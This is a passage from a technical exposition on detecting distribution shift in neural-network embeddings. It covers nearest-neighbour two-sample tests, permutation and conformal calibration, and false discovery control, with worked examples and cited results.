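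## Nearest-neighbour tests that compare a batch with a reference sample

Goodness-of-fit tests need the in-distribution density, which is unknown for a learned embedding. An operator who has stored in-distribution embeddings can instead pool them with the new batch and check whether the two sets separate. If nothing has shifted, the nearest neighbours of each input should include stored and new inputs in proportion to their numbers. If the batch has moved to a different region of the embedding space, the neighbours of new inputs will mostly be other new inputs.

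Friedman and Rafsky (1979), in *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests*, used the minimal spanning tree of the pooled data, the shortest network that links all the points. One of their tests counts the links between points from different samples. In one dimension the tree connects the points in sorted order, so the test reduces to the Wald–Wolfowitz runs test, which counts how often a sorted list switches from one sample to the other. Schilling (1986), in *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the tree with nearest neighbours and derived the null distribution explicitly.

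### Counting neighbours from the same sample

Take $n_1$ reference points and a batch of $n_2$ new inputs, and pool them into $n=n_1+n_2$ points. For each point, find its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other $n-1$. The statistic is the share of these $nk$ comparisons in which the point and its neighbour come from the same sample:

$$T=\frac1{nk}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{r=1}^k I_i(r),$$

where $I_i(r)$ is 1 if the r-th neighbour of point $i$ belongs to the same sample as $i$, and 0 otherwise. A large $T$ is evidence of a shift.

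The null mean follows from counting. If nothing has shifted, the position of a point says nothing about which sample it came from. A reference point has $n_1-1$ fellow reference points among the $n-1$ others, so each of its neighbours is a reference point with probability $(n_1-1)/(n-1)$. The same argument for the batch gives

$$E(T)=\frac{n_1(n_1-1)+n_2(n_2-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

which holds exactly for any density, any dimension and any $k$. With 500 reference points and 500 new inputs it is 0.4995, slightly less than a half because no point can be its own neighbour.

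The variance is harder because the comparisons are not independent. With equal sample sizes, though, the only dependence that matters in large samples comes from mutual neighbours. If A is a neighbour of B and B is a neighbour of A, the sum counts the same pair twice. Let $M$ be the share of neighbour relations that are mutual. Then $nk$ times the variance of $T$ tends to

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1+M}{4}.$$

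For $k=1$ in the plane, 62% of inputs belong to a mutual pair, so $M = 0.62$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.405$. For $k=3$ in ten dimensions, Schilling's table gives $\sigma^2 = 0.425$, which means about 70% of the nearest-neighbour relations are mutual.

Unequal sample sizes bring in a second kind of dependence. Some points are neighbours of many others, and whichever sample such a popular point belongs to, it affects many comparisons at once. Let $V$ be the variance of the number of points that have a given point among their $k$ neighbours, divided by $k$. With $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as the two samples' shares of the pooled data, Schilling's general formula rearranges to

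$$\sigma^2=4\lambda_1^2\lambda_2^2(1+M)+\lambda_1\lambda_2(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2\,V.$$

In large samples, neither $M$ nor $V$ depends on the density. As the sample grows, a point's neighbours get so close that the density is nearly constant around them. A crowded region then looks like a scaled-down copy of a sparse one, and scaling preserves the order of the distances, so it doesn't change which points are neighbours. Henze (1988), in *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test*, proved that the limiting distribution of the count is normal and the same for every density that is continuous almost everywhere. His result also covers non-Euclidean distances and more than two samples.

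### A worked example and the iris data

Suppose that 500 reference points and 500 new inputs in ten dimensions give $T=0.54$ with $k=3$. There are 3,000 comparisons, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.425/3000}=0.0119$, and

$$z=\frac{0.54-0.4995}{0.0119}\approx3.4.$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.0003. Treating the 3,000 comparisons as independent would mean using 0.25 instead of 0.425, which gives $z=4.4$. In a test with a stated false-alarm rate of 5%, that mistake would raise the actual rate to about 10%.

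The limiting variance also hardly depends on the dimension. For $k=3$ and samples of equal size, it falls from 0.445 in one dimension to 0.422 as the dimension tends to infinity, so $z$ in the example stays between 3.3 and 3.4. The operator therefore barely needs to know the dimension, whereas in the test on curved surfaces an error of 0.1 in the dimension could move the statistic by a whole standard error.

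To see what a share of 0.54 might mean, suppose that some of the new inputs are foreign and form a cluster well away from the reference data. If they are a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, $T$ tends to $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, so the observed value corresponds to about 75 foreign inputs out of 500. The test has an even chance of raising an alarm at about 38. With 1,000 points in each sample, the figure is about 54 foreign inputs in 1,000, which is no worse than for the tests that know the density. (They used one neighbour in those calculations, and this one uses three.)

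Schilling tried the test on 50 flowers from each of two similar iris species, using only sepal length and sepal width, the two variables on which the species are most alike. The share $T$ was 0.600 with $k=3$ and 0.615 with $k=10$, but $z$ rose from 2.746 to 5.541. Ten neighbours provide 1,000 comparisons instead of 300, which makes the standard error much smaller.

The second figure may be unreliable, because the theory assumes that the neighbours are a tiny part of the data, and ten neighbours are a tenth of 100 flowers. Kanekar (2025), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, recommends at most one neighbour for every 30 pooled points, or three for the irises.

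### What goes wrong in high dimensions

Schilling's simulations supported the normal approximation in up to about three dimensions with 50 to 100 points, and in up to about ten dimensions with 200 or more. For higher dimensions, he warned that space is mostly empty and that a large part of any sample lies near the edge of the data. The nearest neighbours of points at the edge lie further in and have other points closer to them, so there are fewer mutual neighbours than the theory predicts and more points that share a neighbour. He advised particular caution with densities that have sharp edges, such as the uniform density on a cube.

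When the two samples are the same size, only $M$ matters in the variance formula. The theory overstates $M$, so the test is conservative. When the sizes are very unequal, $V$ matters most, and the theory understates it, so the test raises too many false alarms. For example, with 10,000 reference points, a batch of 100 and $k=3$ in ten dimensions, the theoretical value of $V$ is about 0.9. If a few points that are neighbours of very many others raised $V$ to 5, a nominal 5% test would flag about 23% of ordinary batches.

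High dimension also reduces power. Schilling drew 100 points from each of two normal distributions in ten dimensions whose centres were one standard deviation apart. The test with $k=3$ detected the difference in 67% of trials, though the large-sample theory predicted 97%. When the distributions instead differed by 10% in standard deviation, the theory predicted 20%, but the test detected the difference in only 7% of trials, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate. Power falls because, with 200 points in ten dimensions, even a point's three nearest neighbours are far away and so provide little information about the densities at the point itself.

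A version that weights each point by its location did far better, with 100% and 70%, but the optimal weights depend on the shift. Like the weighted goodness-of-fit test, it may have little power against other shifts. It is also not distribution-free.

### Calibration by shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation altogether. The operator finds the neighbours in the pooled data once and computes $T$. Then the operator shuffles the labels "reference" and "new" at random among the points, recomputes $T$, and repeats this $B$ times. The p-value is

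$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_b$ is the value after the b-th shuffle. With 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

This test is calibrated at any sample size if the pooled inputs are exchangeable. Given the positions of the 1,000 points, every way of splitting them into 500 reference points and 500 new inputs is then equally likely, so the real split's $T$ is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled values. Ties are an exception, but they only make the test more conservative. Popular points, edges and an unknown dimension don't affect the calibration, because they are the same in every shuffle. Schilling found that the permutation and normal-limit versions gave very similar results in his simulations, so the exact test loses little power.

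The test also takes little computing time. Kanekar gives the number of operations as order $N^2$ for the distances between $N$ pooled points and order $NKB$ for $B$ shuffles with $K$ neighbours. The example needs about half a million distances and three million comparisons. For samples too large to shuffle, Kanekar proves that the normal approximation works if the variance is computed from the observed neighbour graph instead of Schilling's limits. *Third and Fourth Moment Phenomena for Monochromatic Edges* (2026) derives sharp conditions for that kind of normality.

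Shuffling also needs far less data than ranking a batch among held-out batches, because one reference sample is enough. But shuffling requires the individual inputs to be exchangeable, while the held-out method only requires the batches to be. A batch that contains near-duplicates, such as successive video frames, violates shuffling's requirement.

If the network saw the reference images in training, their embeddings may be more tightly clustered than those of new images. In that case, a large enough batch of ordinary images will fail the test, so the reference sample should consist of held-out images.

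The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over reference samples as well as batches, so it may not hold for an operator who tests a new batch every day against the same 500 stored images. If those images happen to include too few of some class, they will look different from one ordinary batch after another, and false alarms will tend to come in runs.

### A small batch and a very large reference sample

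The operator of a deployed model may have 10,000 reference embeddings and need a test result after 100 new inputs. If the number of neighbours is fixed, adding reference data can make the test ineffective.

Suppose the model has ten equally common classes and the batch contains images from only five of them. With 100 reference images and $k=3$, $T$ should rise from about 0.50 to 0.67, which is about six standard errors. With 10,000 reference images, the batch is only 1% of the pooled data, so the neighbours of a batch image are almost always reference images, even where the batch is twice as dense as it should be. The expected number of neighbour relations within the batch rises from about three to about six, out of 30,300. $T$ increases by 0.0002, about a third of a standard error.

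The permutation test remains calibrated here, but it has almost no power. The large-sample theory does not cover this case, because Schilling and Henze both assume that each sample remains a fixed share of the pooled data as the data grow.

One remedy is to use a random subset of the reference sample, about as large as the batch, which brings the increase back to six standard errors. The operator has to choose the subset before looking at the result. Another is to use more neighbours, which gives an increase of about three standard errors with all 10,000 reference images and $k=300$.

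Hao Chen and two co-authors proposed a third option, a test that gives more weight to relations within the smaller sample. This removes most of the noise that the reference sample adds, but in the example the expected number of relations the test can use is still only about three.

This loss of power affects batches that fall among the reference data in the wrong proportions. If all 100 new images instead formed their own cluster away from the reference data, $T$ would be 1 and the increase would be about 35 standard errors.

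### Detection thresholds

Schilling proved that his test is consistent, so with enough data it will detect any fixed difference between two densities. Bhattacharya (2015), in *Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs*, worked out how small a difference it can detect with $N$ pooled points. He considered smooth densities indexed by a parameter and let the difference between the two samples' parameters shrink as $N$ grew. The best tests designed for a known family detect parameter differences of order $N^{-1/2}$.

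In up to eight dimensions, the nearest-neighbour test has a detection threshold of $N^{-1/4}$, the same rate as for known densities. From nine dimensions on, the threshold lies somewhere between

$$N^{-1/2+2/d}\quad\text{and}\quad N^{-2/d},$$

depending on the distribution and the direction of the shift.

Bhattacharya's version of the test counts only relations that run from a reference point to a new input, and it rejects when there are too few. In Kanekar's notation, a shift changes the expected count, on the scale of its standard error, by about

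$$-a\sqrt N\,\delta^2+b\sqrt N\left(\frac kN\right)^{2/d}\delta.$$

The first term comes from the separation of the two samples and always lowers the count. It becomes noticeable once $\delta$ reaches $N^{-1/4}$. The second term arises, as with a known density, because the neighbours are some distance away. Its factor $(k/N)^{2/d}$ vanishes quickly in low dimensions, but from nine dimensions on it shrinks so slowly that the second term is larger than the first for small shifts. The sign of the second term depends on the shift. If $b$ is negative, both terms lower the count and the test detects shifts down to the lower threshold. If $b$ is positive, the count rises and the test misses the shift until $\delta$ exceeds the upper threshold.

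For $N=10{,}000$ and $d=512$, the two thresholds are about 0.01 and 0.96. The first is nearly as good as that of a test designed for the family, and the second is nearly useless. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, they are 0.025 and 0.40. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theory keeps $d$ fixed while $N$ grows, omits constants, and assumes that the data fill a region of dimension $d$.

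Bhattacharya's main example is the spherical normal distribution, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and the same variance. The reference sample has variance 2, and the batch has a slightly different variance. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in each sample lie in a thin shell around the centre, and the shell is further out for the sample with the larger variance. Points tend to have neighbours further in, where the data are denser. If the batch has the larger variance, reference points therefore rarely have new inputs among their neighbours, so the count falls and the test raises an alarm.

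An increase in variance is easier to detect in higher dimensions, because the threshold is $N^{-1/2+2/d}$, which is $N^{-0.3}$ for $d=10$ and approaches $N^{-1/2}$ as the dimension grows. If the batch has a smaller variance than the reference sample, reference points have too many new inputs as neighbours, and the threshold is $N^{-2/d}$, or $N^{-0.2}$ for $d=10$. In simulations with 10,000 reference points and 5,000 new inputs in ten dimensions, the power rose quickly for increases in variance but was zero for a range of decreases.

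The second term is exactly zero when two normal distributions differ only in their centres, and the threshold is then $N^{-1/4}$ in every dimension. It also vanishes for Schilling's statistic when the samples are equally large. That statistic counts relations in both directions, so exchanging the two distributions leaves its expected value unchanged, which rules out any effect proportional to $\delta$. An equal split therefore protects against the worst directions but gives up the gain in the favourable ones. The second term is present again when the reference sample is much larger than the batch.

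Kanekar solves this by rejecting when the count is unusually high or unusually low. In nine or more dimensions, this two-sided test reaches the lower threshold in both directions, except where $b$ is zero or the two terms cancel. Kanekar simulated samples of 12,000 and 8,000 points in 25 dimensions and changed the variance of ten coordinates. When the variances mostly fell, the one-sided test had power near zero even for the largest changes, while the two-sided test did about as well as it did for increases.

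The theory also allows the number of neighbours to grow with the sample size. Using more neighbours lowers the threshold of the two-sided test, but not by much in high dimensions. With $N=10{,}000$ and $d=20$, going from one neighbour to ten lowers it from 0.025 to 0.020, ignoring constants.

Hao Chen and Jerome Friedman addressed the same weakness differently in a 2017 test for high-dimensional data and for objects such as networks. Their test counts the links within each sample separately and rejects when the pair of counts is far from its expected value in any direction. If the batch contracts, links become more common within the batch and less common within the reference sample. Much of this change would cancel out in a total, but the test can detect it because it keeps the two counts separate. Kanekar says the test has good power in practice.

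### Batch tests on learned embeddings

The best-known experiments on batch tests for neural networks use two-sample statistics other than nearest-neighbour ones, but they roughly indicate the batch sizes involved. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) applied artificial shifts to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, reduced the images to short vectors in several ways, and compared the shifted test images with held-out validation images rather than the network's training images.

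The best combination overall applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of a trained classifier's ten class probabilities and raised an alarm if the smallest p-value was below 5% divided by ten. The alternative test was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of points within and between the samples. Rabanser and colleagues calibrated MMD by permutation, and it worked best on the output of an untrained autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image. The table shows each combination's detection rate at a 5% significance level, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

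| Batch size | Class probabilities, separate tests | Untrained autoencoder, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run |

The averages again combine very different detection rates. When the batch contained images of only one class, and some of them were moderately rotated, shifted and zoomed, the test on class probabilities detected the change in every trial with 20 images. When the only change was that some or all images of one class were missing, the detection rate was 7% with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Shifts that affected a tenth of the batch were also hard to detect, at 54% with 1,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for single inputs may suit such cases better. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated these experiments and found that adversarial images, which an attacker has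 altered slightly to mislead the classifier, were the hardest to detect when they made up a small part of the batch.

With a large batch, a test can also detect differences that do not matter. Rabanser and colleagues' tests flagged the official split of MNIST into training and test images, which most users take to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. Comparing the two groups of sixes directly gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, but the difference does not harm the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest that, before acting on an alarm, users label a few of the images that look least like the reference sample and check the classifier's accuracy on them.

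Kanekar ran the nearest-neighbour test on a learned embedding of newsgroup articles about baseball and hockey. A pretrained language model turned each article into 384 numbers, which Kanekar reduced to 200. The reference sample consisted of 500 baseball articles, and the batch of 500 articles mixed baseball and hockey in varying proportions. Over 100 repetitions, power increased as the number of neighbours rose from one to 40. The one-sided test, which had failed dramatically in the simulations, performed about as well as the two-sided test. A test based on the average distances within and between the samples was competitive with both. These results are encouraging for the nearest-neighbour test in 200 dimensions, but a change of topic moves the articles to a different region, which the test detects more easily than a change in spread.

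Some newer methods train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) fits a k-NN classifier on half of the pooled data and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the samples are the same size and there is no shift, the accuracy should be about 50%. The paper computes the p-value by shuffling the labels, using 60 to 80 shuffles in a one-dimensional benchmark with 20,000 points per sample. With 60 shuffles, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/61, or 1.6%, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would require more shuffles.

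Much smaller batches can be enough when every input has changed. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on photographs of the same kinds of scene from other collections. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these other collections. They applied standard two-sample tests to the network's penultimate-layer outputs in batches of 16, 32 and 64. The Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images, while others needed larger batches. Six detectors that score one image at a time had AUROCs of only 71% to 77% on the same shift.

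The contrast is plausible, because a change too small to detect in any single photograph can be obvious in the average of 16. But Almansour and Tonguz score the batch tests only by the share of shifted batches they flag. A test that also flagged too many ordinary batches would score well, so comparing the tests requires their false-alarm rates too.

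## Conformal p-values for nearest-neighbour scores

An operator can give any score a known false-alarm rate by ranking new values among values from held-out in-distribution data. If the detector scores whole batches, each of those held-out values takes hundreds of images. A detector that scores single inputs gets one value per image, so the same held-out data provides many more values to rank against. The resulting ranks, called conformal p-values, require no density, intrinsic dimension or large-sample theory.

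### The rank argument

The operator sets aside $n$ in-distribution inputs as a calibration set. These inputs must play no part in training the network and must not belong to the reference sample. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be their scores and $s$ the score of a new input, with larger scores for more unusual inputs. The conformal p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

For example, if 11 of 999 calibration images have a k-NN distance at least as large as the new image's, then $p=12/1000=0.012$.

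The proof that this is a valid p-value takes a few lines. Suppose that the new input is in-distribution, so that all $n+1$ scores are exchangeable. Define the rank of a score as the number of scores, including itself, that are at least as large. The p-value is then the new score's rank divided by $n+1$. At most $r$ scores can have a rank of $r$ or less, because the smallest score in that group has a rank at least as large as the group. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so

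$$P\left(p\le\frac{r}{n+1}\right)\le\frac{r}{n+1}.$$

Setting $r$ to the largest whole number no greater than $\alpha(n+1)$ gives $P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha$. Ties can only make the test more conservative. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give a similar proof and note that the added 1 makes the guarantee exact for any $n$. Without the added 1, this becomes the plain quantile rule, which had a false-alarm rate of 8% instead of 5% with 24 calibration scores.

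For the k-NN distance, the operator measures the distance from every calibration image and every new image to the same reference sample. This sample may consist of training images, even though the network has clustered them too tightly, because the clustering affects the distances of calibration and new images alike. The p-value depends only on the order of the distances, so the unknown intrinsic dimension no longer matters.

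The scoring rule must stay fixed after calibration. If the software added every accepted input to the reference sample, later inputs would have more possible neighbours than the calibration images had. Their distances would tend to be shorter and their p-values larger, and the detector would gradually lose power.

Conformal p-values also keep the information that exact coverage removes. In the earlier example with 1,000 reference points from a standard normal distribution, inputs at 0 and 10 had the same typical coverage. Ranking their typical distances among those of 999 calibration points gives the input at 0 a p-value of about 0.62, while the input at 10 almost certainly gets the smallest possible value, 0.001.

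### Earlier p-values from k-NN graphs

Ranking k-NN distances to obtain p-values is older than the deep k-NN detector. Qian, Root and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs*, build on a method that Zhao and Saligrama published in 2009. Let $G(x)$ be the average distance from $x$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours in a sample of $n$ normal points. The estimated p-value is the share of the sample with a larger average distance:

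$$\hat p(x)=\frac1n\,\#\{i:G(x_i)>G(x)\}.$$

If $K$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, this share converges to the probability that a normal point falls where the density is no higher than at $x$. Accepting all points for which that probability is at least $\alpha$ gives the smallest region that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of the normal data. A small region limits misses because, if an OOD distribution's density never exceeds $C$, the probability of accepting an OOD point is at most $C$ times the region's volume.

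This convergence ensures the right false-alarm rate only in the limit. The formula lacks the added 1, and the same points are both the reference sample and the calibration set. Since a sample point has one fewer possible neighbour than a new point, their distances are not quite exchangeable. The operator could restore exchangeability by adding the new point to the sample and recomputing all $n+1$ average distances, but would have to repeat this for every new input. Exchangeability also requires that the network was not trained on the sample.

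Qian and colleagues were mainly concerned with speed. Computing $G(x)$ requires the distance to every stored point, so they trained a simpler function to put points in the same order and ranked its outputs instead. They proved that this version converges to the same probability. A separate calibration set would give either version a finite-sample guarantee.

### The calibration set actually held

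The guarantee $P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha$ holds on average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. An operator usually collects one calibration set and keeps it for months. If that set contains too few unusual images, the threshold is too low, and the detector raises too many false alarms until someone replaces the set.

If scores are independent and continuous, the realised false-alarm rate has a known distribution. For $n=999$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the detector flags an input when its score exceeds the 50th largest calibration score. The realised rate is the probability that an ordinary score exceeds that threshold. For each calibration score, the probability that an ordinary score exceeds it is uniform between 0 and 1, so the realised rate has the same distribution as the 50th smallest of 999 independent uniform numbers, which is Beta(50, 950). In general, the distribution is Beta$(\ell,\,n+1-\ell)$,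 where $\ell$ is the whole part of $(n+1)\alpha$. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) restates this result.

| Calibration scores | Distribution of the realised rate | Mean | Standard deviation | Exceeded by 1 set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 2.2 points | 9.0% |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 5% | 0.7 points | 6.2% |

With 999 calibration scores and a million inputs a day, one standard deviation in the realised false-alarm rate is about 7,000 false alarms a day. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is approximately the number of calibration scores beyond the threshold. A lower false-alarm rate therefore needs more calibration data to keep the same relative error. With 1,600 calibration scores and a stated rate of 1%, 16 scores lie beyond the threshold, and Bates and colleagues point out that the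 realised rate could still exceed 1.5%.

They therefore propose calibration-conditional p-values, which are valid at every threshold simultaneously for the calibration set actually held, except with a small probability $\delta$ that the operator chooses. The method finds upper limits $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the $i$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers is below $b_i$ for every $i$. It then replaces an ordinary p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$.

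The stronger guarantee reduces power. With $n=1{,}000$, $\delta=10\%$ and limits from a generalised version of the Simes inequality, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. A 5% test then flags only inputs with an ordinary p-value of at most 3.3%. An operator who commits to a single threshold in advance loses less power. Under the Beta distribution, flagging inputs that score above the 41st largest of the 1,000 calibration scores keeps the true false-alarm rate below 5% with over 90% probability, and that rate averages 4.1%.

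The choice of limits matters most for small p-values. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical bound that adds the same amount at every point, would raise the smallest p-value to about 0.04. The Simes limits raise it much less but are inefficient for a single test, even with large calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also use simulation to construct limits that avoid this inefficiency and stay close to the Simes limits for the smallest p-values. The simulation takes a few seconds for calibration sets of up to 10,000 points.

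### Dependence between p-values

Reusing one calibration set for many inputs makes their p-values dependent. If the set contains unusually large distances, every new input gets a larger p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that the correlation between two in-distribution p-values is $1/(n+2)$, and that it stays the same if any transformation, such as a logarithm, is applied to both.

A correlation of 0.001 looks harmless, but it adds up over a large batch. Fisher's test combines $m$ p-values to check whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Its statistic is

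$$T=-2\sum_{j=1}^m\log p_j,$$

which has a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom if the p-values are independent and uniform. For conformal p-values from a shared calibration set, the variance is larger by a factor of about $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma=m/n$. With 1,000 calibration images and a batch of 100, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 5.8%. With a batch of 3,000, the rate is 20.5%, and for one calibration set in ten it exceeds 71.7%.

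Since the mean of $T$ is still about $2m$, shrinking its deviation from $2m$ by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ corrects the test for large $n$. The operator compares

$$2m+\frac{T-2m}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}$$

with the usual chi-squared threshold. This restores the average false-alarm rate, but an individual calibration set may still have a higher one.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

An operator who tests many inputs may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. The share of alarms that are false is called the false discovery proportion, and it is defined as zero if there are no alarms. Its expected value is the false discovery rate.

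The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k\alpha}{m},$$

and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. The reasoning is that a threshold of $t$ should produce at most about $mt$ false alarms. If the detector flags $k$ inputs at that threshold, the false share is at most about $mt/k$, and the procedure picks the largest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$.

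Suppose that 200 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and all 200 lie farther from the reference sample than any of 999 calibration images. Testing each input at the 5% level raises about 690 alarms, including 490 false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% typically flags the inputs with p-values of 0.001 or 0.002, which gives about 220 alarms, including 20 false ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof that their procedure controls the false discovery rate required independent p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have a form of positive dependence under which the procedure still works. Roughly, if one in-distribution input has a larger p-value, the others are more likely to have larger p-values. The false discovery rate is then at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of in-distribution inputs in the batch. When many inputs are OOD, this bound is well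 below $\alpha$. Storey's correction uses an estimate of $\pi_0$ from the data to raise the threshold. The correction can fail under positive dependence in general, but Bates and colleagues proved that it is valid for conformal p-values.

These results again hold on average over calibration sets. Calibration-conditional p-values give a stronger guarantee. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of different inputs are independent, so any procedure designed for independent p-values is valid, except with probability $\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set.

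### The resolution limit

The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, however far the input is from its nearest neighbours. With 999 calibration images, 10,000 inputs and $\alpha=10\%$, the smallest p-value is 0.001, and the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for flagging $k$ inputs is $k/100{,}000$. The threshold reaches 0.001 only at $k=100$, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs.

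If 100 inputs tie at the smallest p-value, the procedure flags them. With fewer ties, it can still flag inputs if enough others have p-values almost as small, such as 200 inputs at 0.002 or below. But if only 50 of the 10,000 inputs are OOD, about ten ordinary inputs will typically share the smallest p-value with them. That makes only 60 ties, so the procedure will usually flag nothing, even if all 50 are plainly OOD, such as photographs of shoes sent to a skin clinic. With calibration-conditional p-values, whose smallest value is 0.0046, the procedure would have to flag at least 460 inputs to flag any.

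Flagging a single input among 10,000 at this level requires 99,999 calibration images. The operator could instead test the inputs in groups of 100, where a p-value of 0.001 is small enough to flag one input. But the guarantee then applies to each group separately, and a group with no OOD inputs has a 10% chance of producing a false alarm. If nearly all of the 100 groups are clean, about ten of them will produce false alarms, and these may outnumber the true ones.

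Another way to obtain smaller p-values is to reuse data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a software package with several such methods. Cross-conformal calibration divides the data into parts and scores each part with a detector fitted to the others. For a k-NN detector on a network trained on other data, this requires removing each part from the reference sample in turn, but no retraining. The calibration set can then be as large as the reference sample, but the validity guarantee is weaker than with a separate calibration set. The package can also replace the ranks with a smooth estimate of the score distribution, which allows arbitrarily small p-values, but Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this has no finite-sample guarantee.

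The basic method is easy to apply because the nonconform package can calibrate a detector that is already fitted. In an example on the Shuttle dataset, a standard anomaly-detection benchmark, Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration points and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The detector, an isolation forest, found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. These figures come from one run, while the guarantee applies to the average over many runs. The package cannot provide valid p-values for detectors whose score for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch.

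### Bounds for the alarms in hand

Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% limits the share of false alarms only on average, so more than 10% of today's alarms could be false. The operator must also fix the level before looking at the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems by giving an upper bound on the false discovery proportion that holds at every threshold at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%.

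Their method works because the joint distribution of the p-values of in-distribution inputs is known. These p-values depend only on how the calibration scores and the new scores interleave, and under exchangeability every order is equally likely. Song and colleagues can therefore simulate the p-values without knowing anything about the network or the data, by drawing $n+m$ uniform random numbers and ranking the last $m$ among the first $n$. From many simulations, they obtain a curve that, with 90% probability, stays above the number of in-distribution inputs flagged, at all thresholds simultaneously. Dividing the curve's value at a threshold by the number of alarms at that threshold gives the bound.

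They tested it on simulated data in 50 dimensions, with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 new points, of which 10% were outliers. The bound held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 runs, against a goal of 90. It held in 92 of 100 runs on a related problem, selecting promising pairs of drugs and disease targets.

They also simulated an analyst who starts with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% and raises the level in steps of 5 points until it selects at least 5% of the inputs. The final level tended to understate the true share of false selections, while the new bound stayed above that share. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be loose at any particular one.

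### Using context

An input may be ordinary in one context and unusual in another, but the k-NN distance ignores context such as the time, the camera or the hospital. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, whose usual number depends on the hour. To compute a localised p-value, the method first estimates how extreme a score is among scores from similar contexts. It then ranks this estimate against those of the calibration points, which makes the p-value valid. To improve the estimates, the method also uses the new inputs, weighted to allow for some being anomalous.

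Wu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary conformal p-values and an earlier localised version that uses only calibration data. The table shows the share of anomalies each method found, with the false discovery rate in brackets. The target rate was 20%, and the scores measured errors in predicting a house price or a number of rentals.

| Data and score | Ordinary | Earlier localised | New localised |
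|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, quantile score | 52.9% (13.3%) | 52.0% (15.3%) | 64.2% (14.0%) |
| House prices, residual score | 56.5% (15.0%) | 61.5% (16.8%) | 79.2% (15.2%) |
| Bicycle rentals, quantile score | 38.3% (14.9%) | 38.8% (20.9%) | 50.2% (16.5%) |
| Bicycle rentals, residual score | 25.8% (14.5%) | 39.3% (23.8%) | 57.3% (15.8%) |

The new method found the most anomalies in every comparison. The earlier method exceeded the target on the bicycle data, which Wu and colleagues attribute to dependence over time. However, both tests suit localised methods, because the house-price anomalies were the 10% of houses with the largest scores within each of two neighbourhood groups, and the bicycle anomalies were artificial increases that depended on the hour. The gain for image embeddings, where the relevant context may be less obvious, has yet to be measured.

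Anomalies may also be more likely in some contexts, as when network attacks concentrate in certain hours. An operator who notices many small p-values at 2 p.m. might want to use a more lenient threshold for that hour, but using the same p-values to set the threshold and to test against it would invalidate the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, solve this by pairing each new input with an additional held-out in-distribution input.

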